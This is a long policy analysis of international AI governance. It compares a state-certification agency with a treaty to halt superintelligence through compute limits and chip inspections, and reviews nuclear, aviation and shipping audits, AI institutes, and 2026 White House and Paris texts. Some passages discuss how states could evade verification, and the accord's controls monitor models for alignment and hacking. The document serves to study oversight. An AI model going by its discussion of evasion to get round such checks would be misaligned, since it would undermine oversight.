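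The stronger argument is therefore for leaving network and management standards with the bodies that set them now, and giving a new agency only the thresholds and the tests for dangerous abilities. The agency would also need the power to make outside standards binding on its members. The treaty's drafters would then have to decide what happens when the ITU or ISO revises a standard. If the treaty fixed one version, the obligation would soon be out of date. If every new version became binding automatically, committees in which companies help to write the text would in effect be making international law. The agency's governing body could instead vote on each new version, which would keep the decision with governments without requiring them to amend the treaty each time.

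## Two designs for a new agency: certifying states and verifying compute

An agency that set thresholds and tests for dangerous abilities would still need to find out whether companies complied with them. It could check governments and leave them to check the companies, or it could check the companies' chips and training runs itself. Researchers have worked out a detailed plan for each approach. One plan aims to make AI development safer while it continues, and the other aims to halt the most advanced development, possibly for decades.

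### The International AI Organization

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies or AI projects. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft. The plan covers civilian AI, meaning all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. It would work like this:

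1. Governments with advanced AI industries set up national regulators and help other countries do the same.
2. The organization and those regulators agree on minimum standards for data centres, AI companies and the regulators themselves.
3. Each state puts the standards into its own law and enforces them.
4. The organization examines whether the state has adopted the standards and can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
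5. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to sell them AI chips.

The plan suggests three kinds of national licence as one possible set of standards. A developer would need a licence for each model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations. A company that used a lot of computing power for training would need a licence of its own, and so would the operator of any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The operator could not rent chips to an unlicensed company and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

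The plan draws on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee aviation and publishes the results. If the US aviation authority finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states in a similar way, and ships from a country that fails may face delays, detention or refusal at foreign ports. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, examines a country's laws and uses eleven defined outcomes to assess whether they work in practice. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. The three bodies don't impose penalties themselves, but governments and markets act on their findings.

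The record of these bodies is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell as a result. They also note that civil aviation had fewer accidents in 2019 than in 1944, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. An AI company may profit from a model whose dangers fall mainly on other people, so it has less reason to cooperate.

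The organization would also monitor companies for governments that asked it to. This would suit a small country that has only one or two AI companies and could hardly justify a specialised regulator. The government would still impose any penalties.

Trager and colleagues leave open whether the organization should belong to the UN, stand alone as a non-profit or combine governments and private members. A non-profit would need no treaty and could start sooner, but it could not become a UN specialised agency because governments would not have created it by agreement. Trager and colleagues expect the new organization to work with existing standard-setters such as ISO and the OECD. ISO could therefore keep writing management standards while the new organization checked whether national regulators applied them.

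### Whether the WTO would allow a trade ban

Certification has little force unless losing it has consequences. Ordinary sanctions invite free riding because each government would rather leave the trade restrictions to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. If Canada kept buying AI products from an uncertified country, Canada would lose its own certificate, and the other members would have to restrict trade with Canada. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to persuade the others to change the rules. However, if a country with a very large market left, the remaining members might abandon the condition or the whole arrangement.

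The World Trade Organization (WTO) limits discrimination between trading partners, so a government whose exports suffered would probably complain there. Trager and colleagues expect the restrictions to survive, although they admit it is debatable how far trade law covers AI. WTO treaties let governments restrict trade to protect life or health, or their essential security interests. A government that relied on the health exception would have to show that its ban was necessary. WTO judges would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available.

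The last of these could be hard to defend. Suppose Canada refused cars from an uncertified country because engineers there had designed them with a locally trained AI model. The judges could agree that dangerous AI threatens lives and still ask how keeping out harmless cars reduces the danger. Refusing the model itself would restrict trade much less. The authors acknowledge that the outcome would depend on how governments designed their controls. A ban limited to AI models and services would be easier to defend, but it would put less pressure on the uncertified country.

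A WTO dispute about shrimp is a close precedent. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way it was applied, because the United States had required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a revised version that allowed other programmes if they were comparably effective. AI certification could pass the same test if the organization judged results and let states choose their own laws, as the plan intends.

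Membership rules could also affect the standing of the regime's standards under WTO law, which presumes that a technical regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows a relevant international standard. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international because new countries could join the organization behind it only by invitation. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states might start the regime and admit others later. Unless that group was open to every WTO member from the beginning, its standards would probably lose this legal advantage.

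A WTO panel would decide the dispute. It could ask the new organization for technical information, but the organization would have no say in the ruling. The losing government could appeal, but the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. Unless governments revive it, an appeal can leave a dispute without a final ruling. The EU, China, Canada and others agreed in 2020 to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States did not join. A dispute between Canada and China over AI certification could therefore reach a binding decision, while one involving the United States probably could not. The United States also argues that each state alone judges its own security needs, a view that WTO panels have rejected.

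### An agreement to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take a much more pessimistic view of the risk. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task, and they fear it could cause human extinction if anyone built it before researchers knew how to control it. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence but let people keep using most existing AI.

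The treaty would create an Executive Council, which would set policy and pay for the work, and a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, check how their owners use them, control research and collect information. The Council would initially consist of just the United States and China, but could add members. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. Other states could join the treaty and comment on it, but could not vote.

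The rules for a training run depend on its size:

- Below 10²² operations, nobody needs to report anything.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, the state must report the run in advance, and inspectors must approve it. The developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal. For further training of an existing model, the limit is 10²³.

The upper limit is about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so the treaty would stop all frontier training. The Technical Body could make exceptions, such as for medical models or self-driving cars. In an emergency, its director could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

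Inspectors cannot enforce limits on training unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared site and give the Technical Body a list of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A group of that size, which the treaty would leave unmonitored, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the threshold for reporting, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban.

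Scher and colleagues would start with the biggest sites, because those are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level in under three hours, and its power lines and waste heat are visible from space. Inspectors would reach clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth and more than 100 by the hundredth. The smallest would take up to two years. Governments would compare owners' declarations with sales records, electricity use and information from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone would miss many chips.

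At declared sites, inspectors would watch the chips in person and with tamper-proof cameras. They could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also restrict the connections between chips, since training requires much faster connections than running a finished model. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

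The treaty leaves much of the work of detecting violations to national intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think an international body does not need its own spy agency, because governments already have strong reasons to watch for them. American and Chinese services would check compliance independently, and the Technical Body would pass them everything it learned. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring.

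The treaty would give existing international bodies very little to do. The IAEA serves as a model, but neither it nor the ITU has a task. The UN Security Council's main role is to hear appeals before members use force. As a last resort, the treaty would let any member sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, even if that state had never joined.

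This provision conflicts with the UN Charter. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Members could agree not to treat strikes on one another's data centres as aggression, though under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. They could not consent on behalf of a country outside the treaty. Bombing such a country's data centre without the Security Council's authorisation would very likely be illegal.

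### One training run under both designs

Suppose Canada takes part in whichever regime exists, and a Canadian company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations on 2,000 H100s. The run would last about three days under Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic assumptions about chip performance.

The run uses fewer than the 10²⁴ operations that Trager and colleagues gave in 2023 as an example threshold for licensing a model. They expected regulators to revise that figure as training became more efficient. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the 2023 figure was equivalent to about 10²³ operations by November 2025, when the draft treaty appeared. The table uses this lower threshold, under which the run needs a licence.

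| Question | International AI Organization | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the run beforehand? | The Canadian regulator | The Technical Body, which informs the United States and China |
| What must the company show? | Its training procedure, data and hardware, and an evaluation of the risks | All its training code, its data under supervision, and the size of the run |
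| Who inspects? | The Canadian regulator, or the organization if Canada asked it to monitor companies | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, with the Technical Body's staff |
| Who must approve the start? | The Canadian regulator | The American and the Chinese inspectors, both in writing |
| Who can order a halt? | The Canadian regulator | The Technical Body, unless Washington or Beijing vetoes its order |
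| What if the company carries on? | Canada penalises the company. If Canada does nothing, it may lose its certificate and its access to markets | Canada must stop the run. If it does not, other members can impose sanctions and, in an extreme case, use force |

The draft treaty is inconsistent about approval. Article IV requires written permission from both countries' inspectors, but the commentary describes only a duty to report. The table follows Article IV because that is the text states would sign. The difference matters for Canada because, under Article IV, either Washington or Beijing could, without giving a reason, stop a Canadian company from training a fairly small model.

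A three-day run also leaves little time to react. If an inspector noticed a dangerous ability on the second day, the Technical Body could order a pause immediately. Under the certification plan, the Canadian regulator could do the same if it was watching closely. But the International AI Organization depends entirely on the national regulator to control any particular run, and it might learn of the problem only when it next audited Canada, long after the company had finished the model.

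A run four times as large, with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, would go through the same steps in the Canadian licensing system. Under the treaty, it would be illegal unless the company obtained an exception.

### Staff, access and secrecy

The two designs would require very different numbers of staff, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the International AI Organization had 100 member states and sent ten auditors to each for a month every second year. It would need the equivalent of about 42 full-time auditors. Now suppose the treaty covered 500 declared sites, with one American and one Chinese inspector always on duty at each. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, so the two countries would need 5,000 inspectors between them. These numbers are invented, but no plausible ones would make the two totals similar. However, certification moves most of the work to national regulators,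 which would all be competing for the same few experts.

The treaty needs so many people partly because the automatic tools are not ready. In principle, a chip could securely report what it was computing, so inspectors would not need to visit. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that could do this reliably when a government might be trying to cheat. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Belfield's plan and several others have the same weakness, because they all depend on computing meters, proofs of compliance or privacy-preserving checks that are not yet good enough for a treaty.

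The International AI Organization would see much less of what companies do, which Trager and colleagues count as an advantage. Inspectors who understand a frontier model well enough to judge its safety may also learn how to build one, and using national regulators as inspectors keeps that knowledge inside the country. The organization would still need some of that knowledge to write good standards. For instance, if a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the licensing threshold ought to fall, but explaining why could reveal the method. Trager and colleagues suggest letting a state recommend a standard without revealing its technical reasons, though they admit this would be less persuasive.

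Under this arrangement, a government may protect its own companies. Trager and colleagues reply that the organization would test whether enforcement works, as the Financial Action Task Force does, rather than rely on what the law says. It could also track who owns AI chips, and powerful states could run their own checks on others, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does. This is a fair answer to lax regulation, but a much weaker one to a government that wants to cheat, because the plan leaves out military AI. A state could place a forbidden project under its defence ministry, and the organization would have no mandate to inspect it.

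The treaty puts verification ahead of secrecy. Inspectors may not carry storage devices out of a training site, but the United States and China would receive whatever the Technical Body learned from the Canadian company. The approved list of methods limits the harm to the company, since a developer that may use only known techniques has few new ones to hide, though its data could still be valuable. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives developers' secrets more protection. Its agency would share information about declared runs only if it found a violation.

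The two texts also distribute power differently. The sister text gives the agency a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council, and lets a majority decide most matters. If the agency does not respond to a proposed run within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, unless the agency has asked for more time. The sister text is probably the older one, because a comment in the 2025 agreement still mentions the "International Superintelligence Agency", which the sister text would create. If so, the institute's researchers moved from a body resembling the UN to one that the United States and China control. They justify giving those two countries control on the grounds that a treaty with few decision-makers can adapt quickly and that nothing will work unless both countries take part.

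### What happens if a great power refuses

Certification can begin without the United States or China, but it would then have little effect on frontier AI. Members would have to restrict trade with the United States, whose models their own companies use. If Canada and the EU refused every product that relied on American AI, they would harm themselves at least as much as the United States. Trager and colleagues would encourage the leading AI states to join by giving them more influence, perhaps through reserved board seats like those at the IAEA. This might attract a government that wants to shape the rules, but it offers nothing to the White House, which objects to global governance of AI altogether.

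The treaty cannot begin unless both countries agree. The main objection is that political will is lacking, which Scher and colleagues concede. They reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that governments can start with easier steps. In the first stages, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration, open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come later. The narrow arrangement on AI incidents that the two governments have negotiated resembles one of these early steps. But it is weak evidence that the later stages will follow, because states have often opened hotlines without then disarming.

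Even if both countries joined, either could block challenge inspections, the treaty's strongest tool. A member that suspects a secret site can request one, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, and nothing in the draft stops a suspected state from voting. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China, China could vote against the inspection. The sister text requires only a majority, which would solve this problem but make both governments less willing to sign. The treaty's remaining safeguards are independent intelligence and the threat of sanctions or force, which already exist without an agency.

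Combining the two plans may therefore be more realistic than using either alone. Most countries have no frontier developers, and certification would give them common rules at a modest cost. The United States and China would need something closer to direct verification, because neither would trust a certificate that relied on the other's regulator. This would apply stricter checks to the strongest states, the reverse of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only those two states could agree to it.

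### Later designs and doubts

The people behind the two plans have also worked together. Trager, Harack, Scher and 24 others wrote a July 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, and Scher and colleagues cite it in support of their chip checks. Trager's 2023 plan had treated chip tracking as optional.

Because training keeps getting more efficient, the treaty also bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher has since addressed this ban, the hardest part of the treaty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support it, including interviews with researchers, AI systems that review companies' code, auditors inside companies and sting operations. Some of these are far from ready. The paper uses the 2025 treaty as its framework but takes no position on how states should design the body that does the checking.

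Much of the research that the treaty forbids could be done on clusters of up to 16 H100s, which it deliberately leaves unmonitored. Researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, but replies that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, which are easier to detect. A legal ban would also deter most people. Scher guesses that it would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. Challenge inspections also have a poor record. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but no state has ever requested one.

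Another 2026 design, "Plan A" from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let development continue for longer. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause development when AI matched top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how long such a pause could last.

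Gan imagines a leading country and another that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. If the second country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more chips. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so both sides would have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Doubling the cost of monitoring would make the agreement unworkable from the first day, and halving it would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, compared with the 60 months that Plan A's pause is meant to last.

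Gan assumed many of the inputs, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and do not predict a date. The mechanism is plausible, and it affects the two agencies differently. Scher and colleagues would let the Council limit chip production and ban research into better chips, which would slow the growth that drives Gan's result. The International AI Organization would have no such power. If it audited each state every two years, a government could start a secret programme after one audit and catch up with the leader well before the next.

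## Voluntary inspection in nuclear energy, aviation, shipping and AI

Both designs need governments to agree first. Until then, outsiders can rarely examine a frontier model without its developer's consent. The main exception is in the European Union, where the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

Voluntary inspection has a longer history in nuclear energy, aviation and shipping than in AI. Aviation audits began as voluntary and became compulsory after three years, and shipping audits did the same after ten. But the five recognised nuclear powers still decide which of their sites the IAEA may inspect, nearly fifty years after the first of them invited the agency to inspect.

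### The nuclear powers' voluntary offers

While governments were negotiating the NPT in the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and other countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would handicap their nuclear industries. Inspectors might interrupt production or pick up trade secrets, and American and British competitors would face neither problem. In December 1967 the United States and Britain therefore offered to open their civilian plants to inspection. The British agreement took effect in 1978, according to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017). The American one followed in 1980, and France, the Soviet Union and China had joined them by 1989. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still gives commercial fairness as the reason for these agreements.

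Each government lists civilian sites, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018) sets out Britain's current terms with the IAEA. Britain may remove a site from its list at any time for national security reasons, and must tell the IAEA in advance but does not need its approval. It can also reject individual inspectors, though repeated refusals that hold up inspections go to the IAEA's Board. Inspectors can read particularly sensitive designs only on British premises. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to other states, and it can publish even a summary only if the Board and the British government both agree.

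Britain has less freedom once the IAEA selects a site. If the IAEA cannot verify that the material there has stayed in civil use, and Britain does not correct the problem, its Board can use its usual procedure for breaches, including a report to the Security Council.

*IAEA Safeguards*, last updated by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in December 2020, lists close to 300 US sites as eligible for IAEA inspection. At that time, the IAEA had selected about 20 of them since 1980 and was inspecting one, a storage vault at Savannah River in South Carolina. An NRC employee accompanies the IAEA on visits to NRC-licensed sites. The US government may shield any activity or component it considers sensitive, but the operator must then make a reasonable effort to supply the necessary data in another way.

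The other four countries are similar. For 2022, Hiroshima for Peace lists a total of ten sites under safeguards across the five countries: three each in France and Britain, two in China, and one each in Russia and the United States. It adds that the IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it carries out there.

The IAEA can conclude very little from so few sites. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, for 2024, the agency found that material in the "selected facilities" had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. A nuclear-armed state could therefore move plutonium from a civilian store into its weapons programme, give proper notice, and still receive the same finding.

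The arrangement has stayed this small because few governments would gain much from expanding it. All five countries already have nuclear weapons, so inspectors are not looking for a secret bomb programme. The IAEA would rather spend its tight budget in places where diverted nuclear material would matter more. Other states got the gesture of fairness they wanted and had no penalty they could impose to get more.

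The United States and China could make the same kind of offer for data centres. Suppose China listed 40, two of which were training models that it had promised not to train, and a new agency inspected eight at random. The agency would have a 36 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the two. If China could remove both from the list beforehand, the chance would be zero, and the United States could not learn from the inspections whether China was keeping its promises. Inspectors could still use the visits to learn how to examine a data centre without seeing a company's secrets.

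### How aviation audits became compulsory

ICAO began offering safety audits in 1996. A government had to request one, and it received the report in confidence.

Governments soon had reasons to accept compulsory audits. The United States had been checking foreign aviation regulators since 1992, and many governments preferred an international examiner to an American one. The first audits also found serious weaknesses, such as too few qualified inspectors. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities recommended making audits compulsory. ICAO's Assembly agreed the next year, and the new programme started on 1 January 1999. By mid-2004 ICAO had audited 181 of its 188 members.

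ICAO now decides when to audit each country. Its auditors examine the national regulator's laws, staff and licensing, and visit airlines and airports to check whether the regulator's supervision works. Auditing regulators is much cheaper than inspecting every airline. It is also less threatening to manufacturers with designs to protect, because the auditors do not certify aircraft.

ICAO's Assembly introduced compulsory audits by resolution, without amending the organization's founding treaty. Each government still formally consents by signing a memorandum with ICAO about its audit. A government could refuse to sign, but other regulators would then suspect it was hiding something and might restrict its airlines.

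ICAO gradually widened access to the reports. From 1999 it gave other governments a summary of each one. In 2006 national aviation chiefs agreed that the public should see the main results too. ICAO still needed each government's consent to publish, but it warned that it would name any that had not consented by March 2008.

Thailand's case shows how much it matters to publish audit findings. ICAO's auditors found serious failings in the country's aviation regulator in early 2015, and Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO put a public red flag against Thailand in June, and the United States downgraded the country in December. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, although ICAO had not fined anyone or closed any routes. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017.

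### Shipping took ten years

In shipping, too, some countries barely supervised the large fleets that they earned fees for registering. A ship follows the law of the country where its owner registers it. The tankers *Erika* and *Prestige*, both sailing under foreign flags, broke up in 1999 and 2002 and polluted the coasts of France and Spain. In 2005 the IMO's Assembly adopted a voluntary audit of how well member states carry out its treaties, and the first audits took place in 2006.

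A government that volunteered for an audit agreed on its scope with the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and received a confidential report. Fewer than half of the IMO's members had volunteered by the time the scheme ended. The countries with the worst supervision had the least reason to volunteer because they had the most to lose from an audit.

European governments then made volunteering worthwhile. In 2009 the EU required its own members to request an audit. In 2011 European ports began to treat some ships as low-risk, partly on the condition that the ship's flag state had undergone the IMO audit. A low-risk ship could go 24 to 36 months between routine inspections, instead of the 10 to 12 months for an ordinary ship. This saved shipowners time and money, giving them a reason to prefer the flags of audited countries.

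The IMO made the audits compulsory by amending its main treaties, using a procedure called tacit acceptance. Under the treaty on safety at sea, for instance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The audit amendments took effect on 1 January 2016, and the IMO now aims to audit every member about once every seven years. The IAEA's amendments need active acceptance and can take decades to enter into force. An AI treaty with tacit acceptance could therefore add compulsory inspections much faster, provided that governments were willing to sign such a clause.

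Shipping audits are even more confidential than aviation audits. The IMO shares general lessons without naming the countries concerned, and a government can withhold its full report from the public. Shippers and insurers therefore learn less from an audit than airline passengers do, and rely more on what port inspectors find on board.

### Testing by national AI institutes

Britain founded the first national AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States and several other countries soon followed. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them.

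In a typical test, the company gives the institute access to a model, sometimes with some of its safeguards switched off. The testers measure, for example, how well it finds flaws in software or whether it can help someone make a pathogen. They send their findings to the company, which decides whether to fix any problems, delay the release or go ahead. The company also decides which models to submit, how early, and how much the testers may see, whereas the IAEA chooses which sites to inspect from lists the nuclear powers provide.

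The United States extended this practice in June 2026. In Executive Order 14409, President Trump told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, to draw up a framework for early access to AI models. Developers would let the government examine a model for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Companies may decline. The government gets no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

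Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House went over its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but would not publish it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this secrecy with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where officials publish at least some of their criteria and courts or outside experts can later review the records. The criteria for AI evaluations can be published even though individual test questions have to stay secret. A Japanese or Kenyan regulator can hardly rely on an American result without knowing what the testers looked for.

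An international network links many of the institutes. It launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China was not among them. The members have tested models together to compare their methods, which matters because two institutes can get different results from the same model. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

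The network has no founding treaty and no inspectors of its own, so it cannot sign a relationship agreement with the UN or obtain a right of entry for its members. If a company refuses to let the British institute test a model, the other institutes can only make their own requests to the company.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

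- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find

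The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly: press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

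These dates fall in a slightly awkward order, because companies have to hire their auditors up to a month before they have the standards the auditors will check. An auditor hired early may help write the standards, and would then be judging its own work.

The auditors will judge whether a company's controls work, much as ICAO judges a regulator and not its aircraft, while the national institutes test the models themselves. An auditor could therefore give good marks to a company that monitors its models carefully, even if one of those models is dangerous. The audit is still worth having because an auditor can find out whether anybody at the company would notice trouble later, whereas a test before release shows what a model did on a few occasions.

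Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own examiner, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Other governments have no part in this process. The accord includes none of the verification between states that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had requested at the Security Council six days earlier. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

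### The Paris declaration

Six weeks later President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a broader text. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed on 9 November, lists the leaders of nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

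The list changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six countries but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society groups. Canada noted that the text was still open for endorsement.

The wording of the texts also differs. In the Canadian text, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification", as does the Dutch text. Canada may have posted an earlier draft. Even in the longer version, the signatories do not name a verifier.

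In the declaration, governments, researchers and developers commit to working on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publishing results that are not sensitive in a standard format. Everyone involved accepts responsibility according to their role. The participants will also share information about serious incidents, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

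Developers accept specific duties to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way to shut down any model they control, even during training or internal use. Their commitment to outside testing is much weaker, because they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices and arrangements. A company that dislikes a particular evaluator could use any of these conditions to refuse.

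The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and accept oversight by those authorities. This fits the work of the national institutes, and the declaration asks their network to help make results comparable across regions. The declaration does not mention a new institution, although it refers approvingly to the Norwegian-Finnish call, which mentions one. On incidents, the signatories will only explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". A new agency could later provide that mechanism, but the declaration's commitments do not depend on one.

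Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak. That criticism is fair, because two companies could publish results in the same format and still disagree about how dangerous a model has to be before they withhold it.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Washington and Paris texts, promising an outside audit of their controls under one and support for outside evaluation of their models under the other. The same examiner might be able to do both, but nobody has arranged this.

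### Three possible inspectors

A new agency, the network of national institutes and private auditors would each have different strengths as inspectors.

| | New agency | Network of national institutes | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | None until states or companies grant it | Models that developers choose to submit, often before release | Whatever the contract allows, possibly including staff and internal records |
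| Independence | Free of companies, but exposed to pressure from its largest funders | No fees from companies, but each institute belongs to a government that may want its own industry to succeed | Weak while the company chooses and pays |
| Trade secrets | Staff from many countries would make developers nervous | Vetted staff, though foreign companies may fear that intelligence services will see the results | Confidentiality contracts, with the risk that auditors also work for competitors |
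| Acceptance by rival states | Best if both rivals are members | Good among allies, poor between the United States and China | Poor unless a public body checks the auditors |

Private auditors could learn the most about an AI company. An auditor who works there for months can read its incident logs and interview the engineers who disagreed with a release, while an institute with a few weeks of access may see only the model. But relying on auditors who depend on their clients is risky. In shipping, governments let private classification societies inspect ships, and the shipowners pay them. One of these societies, Italy's RINA, certified the tanker *Erika* as seaworthy before it broke up. In 2008 a French court convicted RINA, the oil company Total and others over the pollution, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

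The institutes need a developer's cooperation, though not its fees. An institute that publishes an embarrassing result may get the developer's next model later, or not at all. An institute's government may also have other priorities. The NSA, which led the work on the American framework, has a professional interest in models that are good at hacking, so a French company might hesitate to give it such a model.

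Protecting trade secrets is a serious problem for a new agency, but the nuclear agreements offer some solutions. The agency could let governments reject individual inspectors, and it could examine sensitive material on the company's premises and keep its findings from other states. Each concession would reassure developers but make the results less useful to anyone else. For example, a Chinese official would have to trust the agency's word about an American company without being allowed to see the evidence.

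For rival states, that is still better than trusting each other's institutes. But the United States will not join any such agency soon. Three days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected appeals for cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

Financial auditing shows one way to get rival states to accept private auditors. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. China refused for years to let the board inspect auditors on its territory. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 the board announced that it had obtained full access in mainland China and Hong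 Kong.

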